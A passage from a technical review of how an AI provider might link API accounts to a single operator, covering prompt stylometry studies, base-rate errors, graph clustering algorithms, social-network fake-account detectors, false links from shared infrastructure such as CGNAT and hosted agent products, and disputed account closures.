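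The method is only partly stylometry, because it relies heavily on what people say about themselves. Someone who mentions an employer, a city and an unusual hobby is easy to find, but an operator collecting answers to maths problems may reveal none of these.

Two 2026 studies used chat logs. Patel and colleagues took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. Pham and colleagues used SWE-Chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents, and a later part of WildChat. They tried to match the newest quarter of the conversations to users known from older ones.

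| Study and material | Candidates | Text | Correctly identified | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues, posts to blog | 100,000 | Three posts, median 335 words each | 20%, or 10% with abstention | Precision 20%, or over 80% with abstention |
| Narayanan and colleagues, blog to blog | 100,000 | A whole blog | 12%, or about 6% with abstention | Precision 12%, or over 50% with abstention |
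| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | A profile and a posting history | 54%, or 45% at the stricter setting | Precision 90%, or 99% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit film forums | 9,781 | A year of film discussion | 8.5%, or 2.8% at the stricter setting | Precision 90%, or 99% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Reddit histories a year apart | 10,000 | Up to hundreds of comments | About a third | Precision 99% |
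| Patel and colleagues, WildChat | About 830 at a time | One prompt, median 98 characters, against 16 known ones | 64% | Precision 64%, with no abstention |
| Pham and colleagues, SWE-Chat | Up to 146 | Conversations, median 58 words | 50–75% of known users | 10% of unknown users wrongly accepted |
| Pham and colleagues, WildChat | Up to 25,357 | Conversations, median 45 words | Up to about 10% of known users | 10% of unknown users wrongly accepted |

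*Results of the main studies. "Correctly identified" corresponds to recall.*

The number of candidates is probably not the only reason the two WildChat results differ so much. Pham and colleagues removed exact duplicates and any conversation whose first or last 50 characters also appeared under another user. Patel and colleagues selected the users with the most prompts, which makes WildChat's automated programs more likely to be included, and none of the four filters they describe removes repeats. Some of the 64 per cent may therefore come from recognising copied text.

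Patel and colleagues also report that simple measures such as word length and punctuation separate users very well overall but, paradoxically, identify individuals badly. I doubt this is a real property of writers. Their separation statistic measures how far apart the scores of true matches and strangers are, but not which are higher, and their AUC of 0.28 means that strangers usually scored higher. They compared each true match with one profile but gave each stranger the best score from about 830 profiles, which could produce that result.

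Pham and colleagues use a different lenient measure, counting a user as identified if even one conversation leads to the right person. On WildChat, their method identified known users at about the same rate as it wrongly accepted unknown ones. If half the users were known, at most about half of the identifications would be right, and if 1 per cent were known, about one in 100 would be.

The labels are also uncertain, because both studies identify WildChat's users by scrambled IP address, which Pham and colleagues combine with browser details. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that several users may share an address and that one person may appear under several addresses.

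### Why API prompts are harder

No public study appears to have tested stylometry on API accounts with known owners. WildChat's users mostly typed into a chat page. Pham and colleagues removed system prompts and tool definitions from the coding sessions, but these may make up most of the text an API account sends.

Short prompts are hard to attribute even when there are many of them. Using a simple word-frequency method, Patel and colleagues identified the writers of 39 per cent of prompts when they had five samples per user and 62 per cent when they had 20. An API account may send thousands of requests, but if a program generates them all from one template, the provider has only one writing sample, and it may have been written by someone unconnected to the account.

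Code restricts the writer's choices further, since automatic formatters impose the same spacing and layout on everyone. A model trained to recognise authors in ordinary prose may do badly on code. When Kiefer and colleagues trained their language model on stories or forum posts and tested it on reviews, F1 fell by about 0.2. Translation causes a similar loss because the translator, often a machine, chooses the function words and punctuation.

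Stylometry also distinguishes individual writers, and one actor can employ several. If five employees of a company share an account, its prompts will be in five styles. A difference in style is therefore poor evidence that two accounts belong to different actors, as is a difference in payment cards.

When a model writes the prompts, their style may be mostly the model's, and thousands of unrelated customers use the same model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments in which people's work became more similar when they wrote with a language model. This similarity raises *u* for stylistic matches. Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy on texts from 2023 to 2025, but they did not know which texts had been written with a model's help. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) advises analysts to treat AI involvement as a competing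 explanation for a match.

A full paraphrase reduced accuracy from 64 to 43 per cent in Patel and colleagues' chat-log study, but two rewriting tools made almost no difference in Pham and colleagues' study. Pham and colleagues used embeddings of meaning, which a good rewrite leaves mostly intact, so their method probably relied on users' projects and interests at least as much as on their style. An operator could easily disguise their style by having a model rephrase each prompt, but would have to change the work itself to hide its subject.

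### The base rate

Suppose a method finds half of an operator's accounts and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of unrelated ones. If a provider compares one seed account with a million others, it gets about 1,000 wrong candidates. If the operator has 49 other accounts, the provider also gets about 25 right ones, so the odds are about 40 to 1 against any given candidate being right.

A false-match rate may refer to one comparison or to a whole search. Patel and colleagues found 3.4 per cent of true matches at a false-acceptance rate of 0.1 per cent, counting a false acceptance whenever a stranger's prompt matched any of about 830 users. That is roughly one false match in 830,000 comparisons, so searching a million accounts would produce only one or two wrong candidates. I would not rely on this estimate, because it rests on at most about four prompts in each round of testing, and the true matches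 that passed such a strict threshold may include repeated templates.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision changes when most people have no match to find:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πF* + (1 − *π*)*A*).

Here *π* is the share of people who have a match. Of those people, the method correctly identifies a share *T* and misidentifies a share *F*. *A* is the share of people without a match for whom the method names somebody. The researchers calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find at least 9 per cent of matches at 90 per cent precision.

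For that to be true, *A* must be no more than about one in a million. The test included about 5,000 people without a match, so the calculation requires the method to have made no mistakes on them. One mistake would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4 per cent. The method may well be that accurate, but a test of this size can't establish it.

### Short lists and mixed clusters

Stylometry is more useful once other evidence has reduced the number of candidates. At a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, comparing an account with a million others produces about 1,000 false matches, but comparing it with only the 1,000 that share a rare card issuer produces about one. Stylometry can also rank a long list of candidates for an investigator. In one of Lermen and colleagues' Reddit tests, the embedding search often failed to rank the true match first, but placed it in the top 15 of 10,000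 candidates about 80 per cent of the time.

Stylometry can also help separate people within a cluster. If payment and network evidence has tied ten accounts to a relay, differences in style may show that several customers wrote the prompts. A sudden change in style within one account may show that somebody has sold it. The prior odds that two accounts share a writer are much higher within a cluster than among all customers. If those odds are even, a 3-bit match raises them to 8 to 1.

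Pham and colleagues tested something close to this by grouping anonymous conversations by author, without any known users. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines how consistently each group contains a single author's conversations with how much of each author's work it contains. The best methods scored 0.45 to 0.6 on coding sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random grouping. This is accurate enough for choosing which accounts to examine together, but not for banning anyone.

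### The privacy objection

Customers can change a card or an address much more easily than their writing style, and they may not know that the provider is comparing their writing. Patel and colleagues warn of surveillance without users' knowledge. Lermen and colleagues worry that governments could use methods like theirs to unmask dissidents and journalists.

The usual defense of comparing customers' prompts is that the provider already holds the text, often alongside the customer's name and payment details, so the comparison collects nothing new. This argument is fairly convincing when an investigator compares a few accounts that other evidence has already tied to abuse. It is weaker when the provider searches every customer's prompts, because the search can create new information, such as a link between someone's work and private accounts.

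The reply fails for people who use an anonymising proxy, a service that removes their identity before passing on their prompts, because they gave the provider their text on the understanding that it would not know who wrote it. Such a proxy may also look very much like a relay that hides a distillation campaign, so a provider that uses style to separate a relay's customers will also be able to identify a proxy's customers.

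## Grouping linked accounts with graph algorithms

Comparing accounts in pairs gives a provider a list of links, but an operator's accounts seldom all link to each other directly. Many are connected only through other accounts. A provider can treat accounts as nodes and links as edges, then use a graph algorithm to determine which indirect connections to accept and group the accounts accordingly.

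### Building the graph

The raw records form a graph with two kinds of node, accounts and attributes. Each card, phone number, address and prompt template is an attribute node, with an edge to every account that used it. Each edge can also include the dates of use. The graph contains no judgement about who controls what.

The provider uses the first graph to derive a second one that contains only accounts. Two accounts that share an attribute become a candidate pair. The provider scores each pair in bits and, if the score passes a threshold, draws an edge weighted by that score.

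Attributes shared by many accounts can create a very large number of edges when the graph links accounts directly to each other. Linking 1,000 accounts to an address they have all used takes only 1,000 edges, but linking every pair of those accounts can create 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500.

Giving common attributes less weight is often not enough, because many grouping algorithms add up all of an account's edges. In a population of a million, with *m* at 0.2, a match on this address adds 7.6 bits, far too little to link two accounts. But an account with nine true partners, each linked at 30 bits, has 270 bits of edges to them and nearly 7,600 bits to the other 999 users of the address. The provider therefore has to leave out weak edges or divide the address's 7.6 bits among the 999 edges. It could also delete every widely shared attribute, but these may include an operator's own card or server,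 so someone should review them first.

### Connected components

Suppose one operator controls accounts A to D, and an unrelated customer controls E to H. Every pair within each group has a strong link. D and E have a false link, perhaps because both used the same proxy exit in the same hour.

```
A ─── B         F ─── G
│ ╲ ╱ │         │ ╲ ╱ │
│ ╱ ╲ │         │ ╱ ╲ │
C ─── D ─────── E ─── H
```

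*Eight accounts with 13 links, of which only D–E is false.*

The simplest way to form clusters is to put two accounts together whenever any chain of edges connects them. These clusters are the graph's connected components. The method is fast, and an investigator can always show the chain that links two accounts. Here it returns one cluster of eight accounts, so banning the operator's cluster would also ban the customer.

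Larger groups are more fragile, because there are more places for a false link to appear. Two unrelated groups of 50 accounts have 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs that cross between them. If one such pair in 10,000 gets a false link, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

Across a whole customer base, even a very low rate of false links can join many unrelated accounts. Among a million accounts, one false link per million unrelated pairs gives the average account one false link. In a random graph, a giant component begins to form at exactly that density. At twice that rate, about 80 per cent of all accounts would be in a single cluster. Real false links are concentrated around particular offices and proxies, so the large cluster would form less abruptly, but a provider that relies on connected components still needs a very strict threshold for each link.

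### Modularity and its resolution limit

Community detection asks for more than a chain. It looks for groups with many more links inside them than chance would produce. The usual measure is modularity, which Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write as

*Q* = Σ [*l*ₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)²],

where the sum runs over all clusters, *L* is the number of links in the whole graph, *l*ₛ is the number inside cluster *s*, and *d*ₛ adds up the links of each account in the cluster. The second term is the share of links that would fall inside the cluster if the same accounts had the same numbers of links but random partners.

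In the drawing, *L* is 13, and each group of four has 6 internal links and a *d* of 13. Keeping the groups apart gives a modularity of 2 × (6/13 − 1/4) = 0.42, while one cluster of eight gives zero. Maximising modularity therefore separates the customer from the operator despite the false link.

Unfortunately, the answer changes when the same eight accounts are part of a larger graph. Merging two clusters that have one link between them changes *Q* by

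1/*L* − *d*₁*d*₂/(2*L*²),

which is positive whenever *L* is greater than *d*₁*d*₂/2. With both values at 13, the limit is 84.5. Once the provider's graph has 85 links, maximising modularity puts all eight accounts in one cluster, although nothing about them has changed. The reason is that in a large graph chance would produce less than one link between two small groups, so a single link looks like an excess.

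Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit. They give the example of 30 groups of five, each fully linked internally and joined in a ring by single links. The correct partition has a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888. In general, two groups joined by one link may be merged if each has fewer than about √(*L*/2) internal links, where *L* is the number of links in the whole graph. For a graph with a million links, that threshold is about 707, so even two fully linked groups of 38 accounts could be merged. *Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (2007) warns that one accidental link can make two small communities inseparable.

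Edge weights raise the limit. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) reports that suitable weights allow much finer resolution. If the link between D and E weighed a tenth as much as the others, the two groups would stay separate until the graph's total weight equaled that of about 730 ordinary links, instead of 85. That limit is still tiny for a provider with a million customers.

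Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe an alternative measure without this limit, the Constant Potts Model. It maximises

Σ [*e*ₛ − *γn*ₛ(*n*ₛ − 1)/2],

where *e*ₛ is the number of links inside a cluster, *n*ₛ is its number of accounts and *γ* is a density that the analyst chooses. Roughly speaking, accounts stay together if a share *γ* or more of their possible links exist. Only one of the 16 possible links between the two groups in the drawing exists, so any *γ* between 1/16 and 1 separates them, however large the rest of the graph. The difficulty is choosing *γ*. A careful operator's accounts may form little more than a chain, and a value high enough to resist false links could break that chain into pieces.

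### Louvain and Leiden

Finding the best partition of a large graph is impractical, so providers would use an approximation such as the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every account in its own cluster, then moves accounts one at a time into whichever neighbouring cluster raises the score most. When no move raises the score, it turns each cluster into a single node and repeats these steps on the smaller graph.

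Traag and colleagues found a serious defect in this procedure. Suppose account X is the only link between two halves of a cluster. Louvain may later move X into a larger cluster, such as one around a reseller. The two halves can still have enough internal links that moving any single account out wouldn't improve the clustering score, so they stay in one cluster with no path between them within it. Once that cluster has been merged into a single node, Louvain can't split it. In their experiments, up to 25 per cent of Louvain's clusters were badly connected and up to 16 per cent were completely disconnected. Running Louvain again from its own result made the problem worse.

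When a cluster of accounts is disconnected, no chain of evidence within it connects one part to the other. An investigator therefore could not use the cluster to justify banning the accounts in one part because of those in the other.

Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step between moving the accounts and shrinking the graph. Within each cluster, it starts from single accounts and merges only those sufficiently well connected to the rest of the cluster. A cluster with two loosely connected halves splits into two subclusters. Leiden then builds the smaller graph from the subclusters, so later rounds can move them into different clusters. Traag and colleagues prove that every cluster it returns is connected, and it also runs faster than Louvain.

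The resolution limit comes from modularity itself, so Leiden does not remove it. In a large graph, the cluster of eight in the drawing has the higher score and is connected through D and E, so Leiden would keep it too. Using Leiden with the Constant Potts Model avoids both problems.

### Using evidence against a link

Unlike modularity and connected components, correlation clustering distinguishes two accounts that merely lack a link from two that probably have different owners. Each pair of accounts gets a positive or negative score, and the algorithm looks for the partition with the highest total score within clusters. It does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

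Suppose the pair D and E scores +10, while the other 15 pairs across the two groups score −1 each because their cards and client programs differ. Merging the groups would change the total score by 10 − 15 = −5, so the groups stay separate. As with the Constant Potts Model, the size of the rest of the graph doesn't affect this result.

The grouping depends on the score for pairs that share little. Take three accounts from the earlier worked example. A and B share a card, address block and fingerprint, which gives 10.4 bits after the prior. B and C also score 10.4, because they share the fingerprint and a second card and address block. A and C share only the fingerprint, so they score −28.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 3.2 = −26.2. Grouping all three gives a total of 20.8 − 26.2 = −5.4, while grouping only A and B gives 10.4. The algorithm would therefore leave C out, cutting the link between B and C even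 though the odds in favour of that link are about 1,350 to 1.

The prior causes this mistake because it lowers each pair's score separately, even though A and C must share an actor if the other two links are correct. It would be better to score a lack of shared attributes near zero and reserve large negative scores for evidence that is hard to fake, such as separate identity checks passed by two businesses.

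### Ranking accounts by closeness to a seed

An investigator who already has a seed account needs a ranking of the other accounts more than a partition of all accounts. One method gives the seed a score of 1, then repeatedly divides each account's score among its neighbours, either equally or in proportion to edge weights. Dividing each final score by the account's number of links stops accounts from ranking high merely because they have many neighbours.

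With A as the seed in the drawing, B and C each score 0.074 per link after three rounds, D scores 0.063, E scores 0.014, and F, G and H each score 0.007. The false link passes some suspicion to the customer, but the operator's accounts still rank clearly first. The process has to stop early because after many rounds every account in the component has the same score per link.

SybilRank applies this idea in reverse, by spreading trust from accounts known to be honest. A sybil is one of several fake identities that belong to the same person. BlogThinkBig's *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous Sybil attacks* reports that Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users, deployed SybilRank. It also reports that a prototype processed a graph of 160 million nodes in 33 hours on 11 ordinary machines. The number of rounds of spreading trust grows only with the logarithm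 of the number of nodes, according to the documentation of Ultipa, a graph-database company.

Trust spreads well through friendships because a fake account has to persuade real people to accept them. API customers have no friendships, and an honest company may share no card, address or prompt with anyone, so it would get no trust however long it had been a customer. Spreading suspicion from known bad accounts is therefore a better fit, and the same scoring can run on edges based on timing or prompts. The scoring only ranks accounts, so the provider still has to choose a cut-off for which ones to attribute to the operator.

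### Detection at registration on WeChat

The best-documented use of such graphs is on social networks, where the aim was to find fake or abusive accounts. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes Ianus, a system that the Chinese social network WeChat deployed to check each day's new accounts. Ianus scores pairs of accounts on how similar and how abnormal their registration details are. In the resulting graph, fake accounts are densely connected, while genuine ones have few or no edges. The system flagged about 400,000 accounts as fake per million registrations, and WeChat's security team put its average precision above 96 per cent.

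*Study of Wechat Sybil Detection* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2021), by some of the same researchers, describes a later version that does not need labelled accounts for training. It assigns weights to 17 features, such as 2.0 for a shared device, 1.5 for a shared Wi-Fi router, 1.0 for a shared phone prefix and 0.5 for a shared app version. The system adds an edge between two accounts if their total exceeds 3.5, and the connected components form the clusters. Using blocking, which limits comparisons to accounts that share attribute values, it processed about ten million registrations in 100 minutes.

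This method can link accounts that belong to different people. Two siblings who sign up on the same day with the same kind of phone would share a router (1.5), an address (0.5), an address prefix (1.0), an app version (0.5) and an operating system (0.5). These weights add up to 4.0, which is enough for an edge between their accounts. A second filter is meant to protect such users. It adds up each account's edge weights, applies the tanh function and keeps only scores above 0.75. But every linked account has a total edge weight of at least 3.5, and tanh(3.5) is 0.998, so with the published settings the filter excludes none of them.

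Some features are also better evidence of abuse than of common ownership. Two accounts score an extra point if both run an outdated version of the app, and another if both have random-looking names. They also score a point for sharing a value that unusually many accounts have, such as an address with more than 40 registrations, whereas a match weight would be lower for such a common value. This scoring may work well for finding fake accounts in bulk, but it would be a poor way to decide which of them belong to the same operator.

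Yang and colleagues tested the system on 10.4 million registrations from one week of October 2017, of which 5 million were malicious. Precision was about 96 per cent, and recall, the share of malicious accounts found, was 50 to 60 per cent. They had tuned the weights on the first day of that week, so a test on 6.9 million registrations from November is more informative. In that test, precision fell to about 92 per cent and recall rose to about 70 per cent.

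Those precision figures depend on nearly half of the registrations being fake. At 60 per cent recall, the October result implies that the system wrongly flagged about 2.3 per cent of honest accounts. If only 1 per cent of an AI provider's new accounts were abusive, the same error rates would give a precision of about 21 per cent.

### Features from neighbouring accounts at Facebook

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Facebook used to classify each account individually, without forming clusters. The system relies on the properties of the account's neighbours in the graph, such as the average age of its friends or a statistic about the other accounts that registered from its IP address. It follows edges about two steps out, samples at most 50 neighbours for each feature and computes more than 20,000 features per account.

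Xu and colleagues deliberately left out the account's own attributes. An early spam-detection model had learned to treat almost everyone who posted a link as abusive, and a spammer could evade it by putting the link in a picture. The attributes of a friend's friends are much harder for a spammer to change.

A neural network first learned from a very large set of imprecise labels, which came mostly from existing rules and user reports, and reduced the features to a short list of numbers. A set of decision trees then learned from 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had labelled.

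| Facebook accounts tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sample that had already passed early checks, half of it abusive | 95% | 50% |
| Random sample of all active accounts | 95% | 98% |
| Accounts that other systems had missed, during a month of use | At least 97% | About 27% |

*Results for Deep Entity Classification. The last recall figure follows from the estimated change in the number of abusive accounts.*

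The last row is the most relevant to a provider that already has other defences. Facebook estimated that 3.8 per cent of accounts were abusive with the system and that 5.2 per cent would have been without it, so the system removed about 27 per cent of the abusive accounts that the other systems had missed. Xu and colleagues saw no sign that attackers were adapting during the month, although attackers had adapted to some earlier systems within hours.

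An AI provider could compute similar features, such as the share of accounts it has banned on the same address block. The protection would be weaker, because an operator controls every account on its own card or server and can make them all look ordinary. Investigators also have little to check, because the neural network doesn't show which neighbours led to a decision. Xu and colleagues consider an attack in which abusive accounts befriend an innocent user to make that user look guilty. They think the user would have to accept many friend requests for this to work, and they let flagged accounts ask for human review.

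### Recent work on coordinated accounts

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) mentions recent methods that track how communities change over time across several layers of links, and others that combine graphs with language models to recognise unfamiliar campaigns.

Their own method starts without any links between accounts. It first checks whether an outcome looks distorted, such as the ratings a product received in some period. The evidence for period *t*, written *d*ₜ, is the distance between the observed ratings and the product's usual ones, minus the distance that chance alone would produce. Only then does the method look at who took part. An account's score is

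*S* = Σ *a*ₜ*d*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is its number of actions in period *t*. Honest accounts should enter distorted and normal periods about equally, so their positive and negative evidence tends to cancel. An AI provider might apply the same idea to the mix of tasks sent to one model each hour.

The method relies on operators reusing accounts to recover what the accounts cost. Guo and colleagues inserted fake five-star ratings into historical Amazon reviews and varied the number per invented account. The AUC was 0.50 with one rating per account and 0.80 with 16, although this comparison did not control for how active the accounts were. When the researchers matched each account with an equally active clean copy, the AUC was 0.74 with eight ratings per account.

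The distortion score complements graph evidence. In a test that mixed accounts that distorted ratings with accounts that repeatedly acted in the same teams, the distortion score alone reached an AUC of 0.62, a score for shared activity reached 0.75, and the sum of the two reached 0.87. Guo and colleagues built the mixture so that each score could detect only one kind of account. The test therefore shows that the two signals can differ, but not how much combining them would improve detection on a real platform.

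Two other results are less encouraging. To find half of the planted accounts among about 1.7 million real ones, an investigator would have to inspect 5,144 accounts ranked by distortion score, but only 907 ranked by simple activity. In a simulation where the campaign never paused, the AUC fell to 0.51 because there were no normal periods in which honest accounts could appear. A distillation campaign that runs day and night could have the same effect.

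### Keeping the graph up to date

A provider gets new accounts every minute and can't regroup every account each time one arrives. Instead, the provider can use the attribute nodes to find which existing accounts to compare the new one with, and Leiden can start from the previous clusters. After its first pass, Leiden revisits only accounts whose neighbourhood has changed. A provider could apply the same rule from the start by queueing only the new account and its neighbours. If the new account would join two large clusters, a person should probably review it before the clusters are merged, since a single false link could be responsible.

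Clusters also need lasting identifiers, because investigators attach notes and decisions to them. But Leiden makes some choices at random, so it may return slightly different groups from the same data. One solution is to match new clusters to old ones by their overlap. Suppose a new run replaces a cluster of 40 accounts with two clusters, one containing 30 of the old members and the other containing the remaining 10 plus 2 others. The larger has a Jaccard similarity of 30/40 = 0.75 with the old cluster, so it keeps the identifier. The smaller has a similarity of only 10/42 = 0.24, so it gets a new identifier and a note of where it came from. The provider should also save the membership on which it based each ban, or it won't be able to reconstruct the decision later.

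Links should weaken with age as evidence of who controls the accounts now, since operators sell accounts and internet providers reassign addresses. With a half-life of 30 days, an address match worth 14.3 bits would be worth 7.2 after a month and 3.6 after two. A card match could have a much longer half-life. An old match is still equally good evidence of who controlled the accounts at the time of the match, so the provider should keep the original record. Otherwise an operator could escape a history of abuse by leaving accounts idle for a few months.

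Correcting a false link is easy if every edge records the attributes behind it. Suppose an investigator learns that D and E shared only a proxy exit. Removing the exit's contribution deletes the edge between them, and regrouping the eight accounts then separates the customer from the operator without changing any other cluster. For the address with 1,000 accounts, changing one attribute node corrects all 499,500 pairs. The provider also needs to record the correction as a rule so the next run does not rebuild the link from the same logs.

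The mistake may already have spread to other accounts by then. If the provider used F as a seed while F was in the operator's cluster, it needs to rescore every account it found through F, and it may need to reinstate F.

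## False links from shared infrastructure

The false link between D and E came from a proxy exit that two strangers used in the same hour. Many ordinary arrangements also give unrelated customers the same address, card, client or prompt, often without their knowledge.

### Carrier-grade address translation

IPv4 allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries had run out of free ones by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded by putting many subscribers behind one public address, a technique called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). A home router does the same for the devices in one house, and CGNAT adds a second layer, so an AI company may see hundreds or thousands of households and phones as a single address.

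Nothing in a request marks its IP address as shared. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) describes how Cloudflare learned to recognise shared addresses, starting by collecting examples. More than 9,000 measurement probes inside ordinary networks traced the route to their own public addresses. A route that passes through the range reserved for carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) is a strong sign that the network uses it. The researchers also searched domain-name records for words such as "cgnat", and subscribed to VPNs to collect their exit addresses. The resulting collection had over 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses without large-scale sharing.

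They then trained a decision-tree model on a 1 per cent sample of Cloudflare's request logs. The diversity of an address's traffic mattered more than its volume. Thousands of people behind one address use many kinds of client and visit many unrelated sites, whereas a scanner on a rented server may send as many requests with little variety. The model correctly classified 98 per cent of the addresses in blocks it had not seen before, and most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it labelled as CGNAT. The test addresses came from the same sources as the training examples, so accuracy may be lower for carriers that neither host a probe nor label their addresses.

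Cloudflare's bot detection labelled a median of 4.8 per cent of requests from CGNAT addresses as bot traffic, compared with 4.7 per cent from other addresses. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses (7 against 13.1 per cent). Cloudflare's customers nevertheless rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often, probably because hundreds of visitors sharing an address can easily exceed a limit meant for one.

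Much of Africa and of Central and South-East Asia relies on CGNAT, and African addresses had the most distinct clients behind each one. Giotsas and Fayed attribute the regional differences to history, since the largest blocks of addresses went to North America and Europe decades ago. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla, Fayed and colleagues examined 195.8 million addresses that sent requests to Cloudflare on 26 February 2025. The busiest 5 per cent sent 55 per cent of all requests, with shares of 57 per cent in the United States and 83 per cent in Zimbabwe. The number of addresses per person in a country hardly predicted how concentrated its traffic was, which casts some doubt on the historical explanation. The correlations were 0.19 for requests and −0.15 for client types. The dominance of one internet company didn't predict concentration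 either. A single company carries 99.5 per cent of Syria's requests, yet Syrian traffic is among the most evenly spread. An AI company therefore can't correct for address sharing by country and has to examine each network.

Habib and colleagues removed automated requests, so their figures cover only people using browsers. For an AI company, CGNAT mostly affects sign-ups, console logins, chat and scripts that developers run at home. API traffic from rented servers has other problems.

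Strangers who share an address through CGNAT often match on other signals too. Two strangers on one Zimbabwean carrier share a country, a time zone and quite possibly a bank. Suppose a card issuer serves one in 1,000 of an AI company's customers worldwide but one in three of those in Zimbabwe. A matching issuer adds about 10 bits of evidence that one actor controls both accounts if the company uses the worldwide rate, but only 1.6 bits if it uses the local rate. A company that uses worldwide rates for everyone will tend to make more false links in countries where it has few customers.

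### Offices, clouds, gateways and hosted products

| Arrangement | Signals that agree between strangers | What often still differs |
|---|---|---|
| CGNAT | Address, address block, same-hour activity | Card, client, prompts |
| Office or university | Address, email domain, device setup, sign-up hour | Card, writing style |
| Commercial VPN | Exit address, apparent country | Card, client, network delay |
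| Cloud exit | Address, network operator, sometimes client | Card, prompts, timing |
| Corporate AI gateway | Address, Client Hello, timing, sometimes API key | Subject of the work, user labels |
| Agency that pays for clients | Card, billing details, sign-up browser, templates | Later logins, subject of the work |
| Hosted agent product | Address, client, system prompt, tools, schedule | Card, the user's own task |

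*How common arrangements corrupt the signals that link accounts.*

A university course can make separate students' accounts look linked on almost every signal except the payment card. For example, two hundred students might register in the same hour, from one IP address and on identical laboratory computers, then send the same assignment. A VPN is less of a problem because it usually doesn't change the client or payment details.

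Cloud platforms often send many customers' traffic out through the same addresses, and a rented server's address passes to another customer when the rental ends. Habib and colleagues note that large cloud companies already reallocate and reuse addresses freely, and the researchers expect this to continue under IPv6. An exact match on a cloud address is therefore weaker evidence than a match on a home connection, even if the two requests arrive close together.

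A corporate AI gateway routes a whole company's requests through one point. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Lu, Johnson and Kumar, describes Cloudflare's gateway, which handles a company's own applications as well as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Staff often share API keys, and a security engineer at the logistics company Flexport complains that this makes it almost impossible to tell who is using a service. The AI company has little chance of telling users apart if their own employer can't. Cloudflare's gateway can now attach a verified identity to each request, which the employer uses for its own logs and spending limits. It can also move users to a cheaper model when they exceed their budgets. If two unrelated companies reset their budgets on the first of the month, their accounts may return to the expensive model at the same time, much as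 a campaign's accounts would switch models together after a new release.

Agencies are a harder case because the link may once have been correct. If an agency sets up accounts for five clients, pays for them and writes their prompts, it controls what those accounts do. After it hands them over, the agency's old payment card and sign-up browser still link five unrelated businesses.

Hosted agent products probably produce the most convincing false links. Some let customers supply their own API keys, then send every customer's requests from the same servers, with the same client and system prompt. Suppose such a product has 200 customers among an AI company's million accounts, and that half of all same-actor pairs agree on each of these three signals. By the formula for rare values, each match adds 11.3 bits. If the company treats the matches as independent, they total 33.9 bits. Adding the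 prior of −28.6 bits gives odds of nearly 40 to 1 that any two customers are the same actor, so the company would link all 19,900 pairs. If it instead recognises that the product explains all three matches and counts them once, the odds are about 160,000 to 1 against.

### Documented closures

YouTube has recently closed channels over links that their owners dispute. It forbids anyone whose channel it has terminated to run another (YouTube, *Channel or account terminations*), so a person can lose every channel over a single finding of common ownership. In November 2025, Enderman, a technology presenter with over 350,000 subscribers, lost channels because of an alleged link to a Japanese channel with copyright strikes. Enderman denied any connection and later recovered the main channel, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports that YouTube also restored a channel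 with more than 88,000 subscribers after an appeal.

Enderman blamed AI, but SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* notes that it is unclear how YouTube connects channels. PPC Land reports that YouTube staff reviewed hundreds of complaints about terminations of all kinds, upheld the vast majority of the terminations, reversed a handful and found no bug. If there was no bug, the system made the mistaken links while working as intended.

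A company can also link accounts through a relationship that has already ended. Google closed the Google Play developer account of Raya Games and the personal account of its owner, Ali Nadalizadeh. According to Android Police's report, *Google terminated a company's Play Store account*, Nadalizadeh traced the closure to a former employee who had left in 2019 and whose own developer account Google had terminated in December 2021. Google later reinstated the accounts.

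Apple's removal of Dash, a documentation browser for programmers, is much less clear. In October 2016 Apple accused its developer, Bogdan Popescu, of almost 1,000 fraudulent reviews across two accounts. Engadget's *Apple suspends developer account over 'review fraud'* (2016) quotes a recorded call in which an Apple representative said that the accounts shared test devices and a credit card. Popescu said in Kapeli's *Dash and Apple* that he had paid for a relative's membership three or four years earlier and passed on old hardware. But 9to5Mac reports that Popescu's website had once promoted apps from the second account. The accounts were plainly connected, but a card shared years earlier can't establish the disputed point, which was who controlled the second account when the fraudulent reviews appeared.

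No court or established outlet appears to have documented a false link between accounts at an AI company. The nearest case is Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts for about 15 hours in April 2026. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic's notice cited "a high volume of signals associated with your account" without identifying them. Belo's technology chief called the suspension an apparent false positive. The accounts did belong together, so the case shows the harm of suspending a whole group at once, whatever the original mistake was.

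### Defences and what they miss

An AI company can list shared addresses, drawing on classifiers like Cloudflare's and known VPN exits, and give matches on them little or no weight. But operators can use those addresses too. In the earlier worked example, 74 pairs of the operator's accounts share a card and an address block. If the company ignored the address, the odds that the accounts in each pair belong to the same actor would be below even, so a search of all accounts would miss all 74 pairs.

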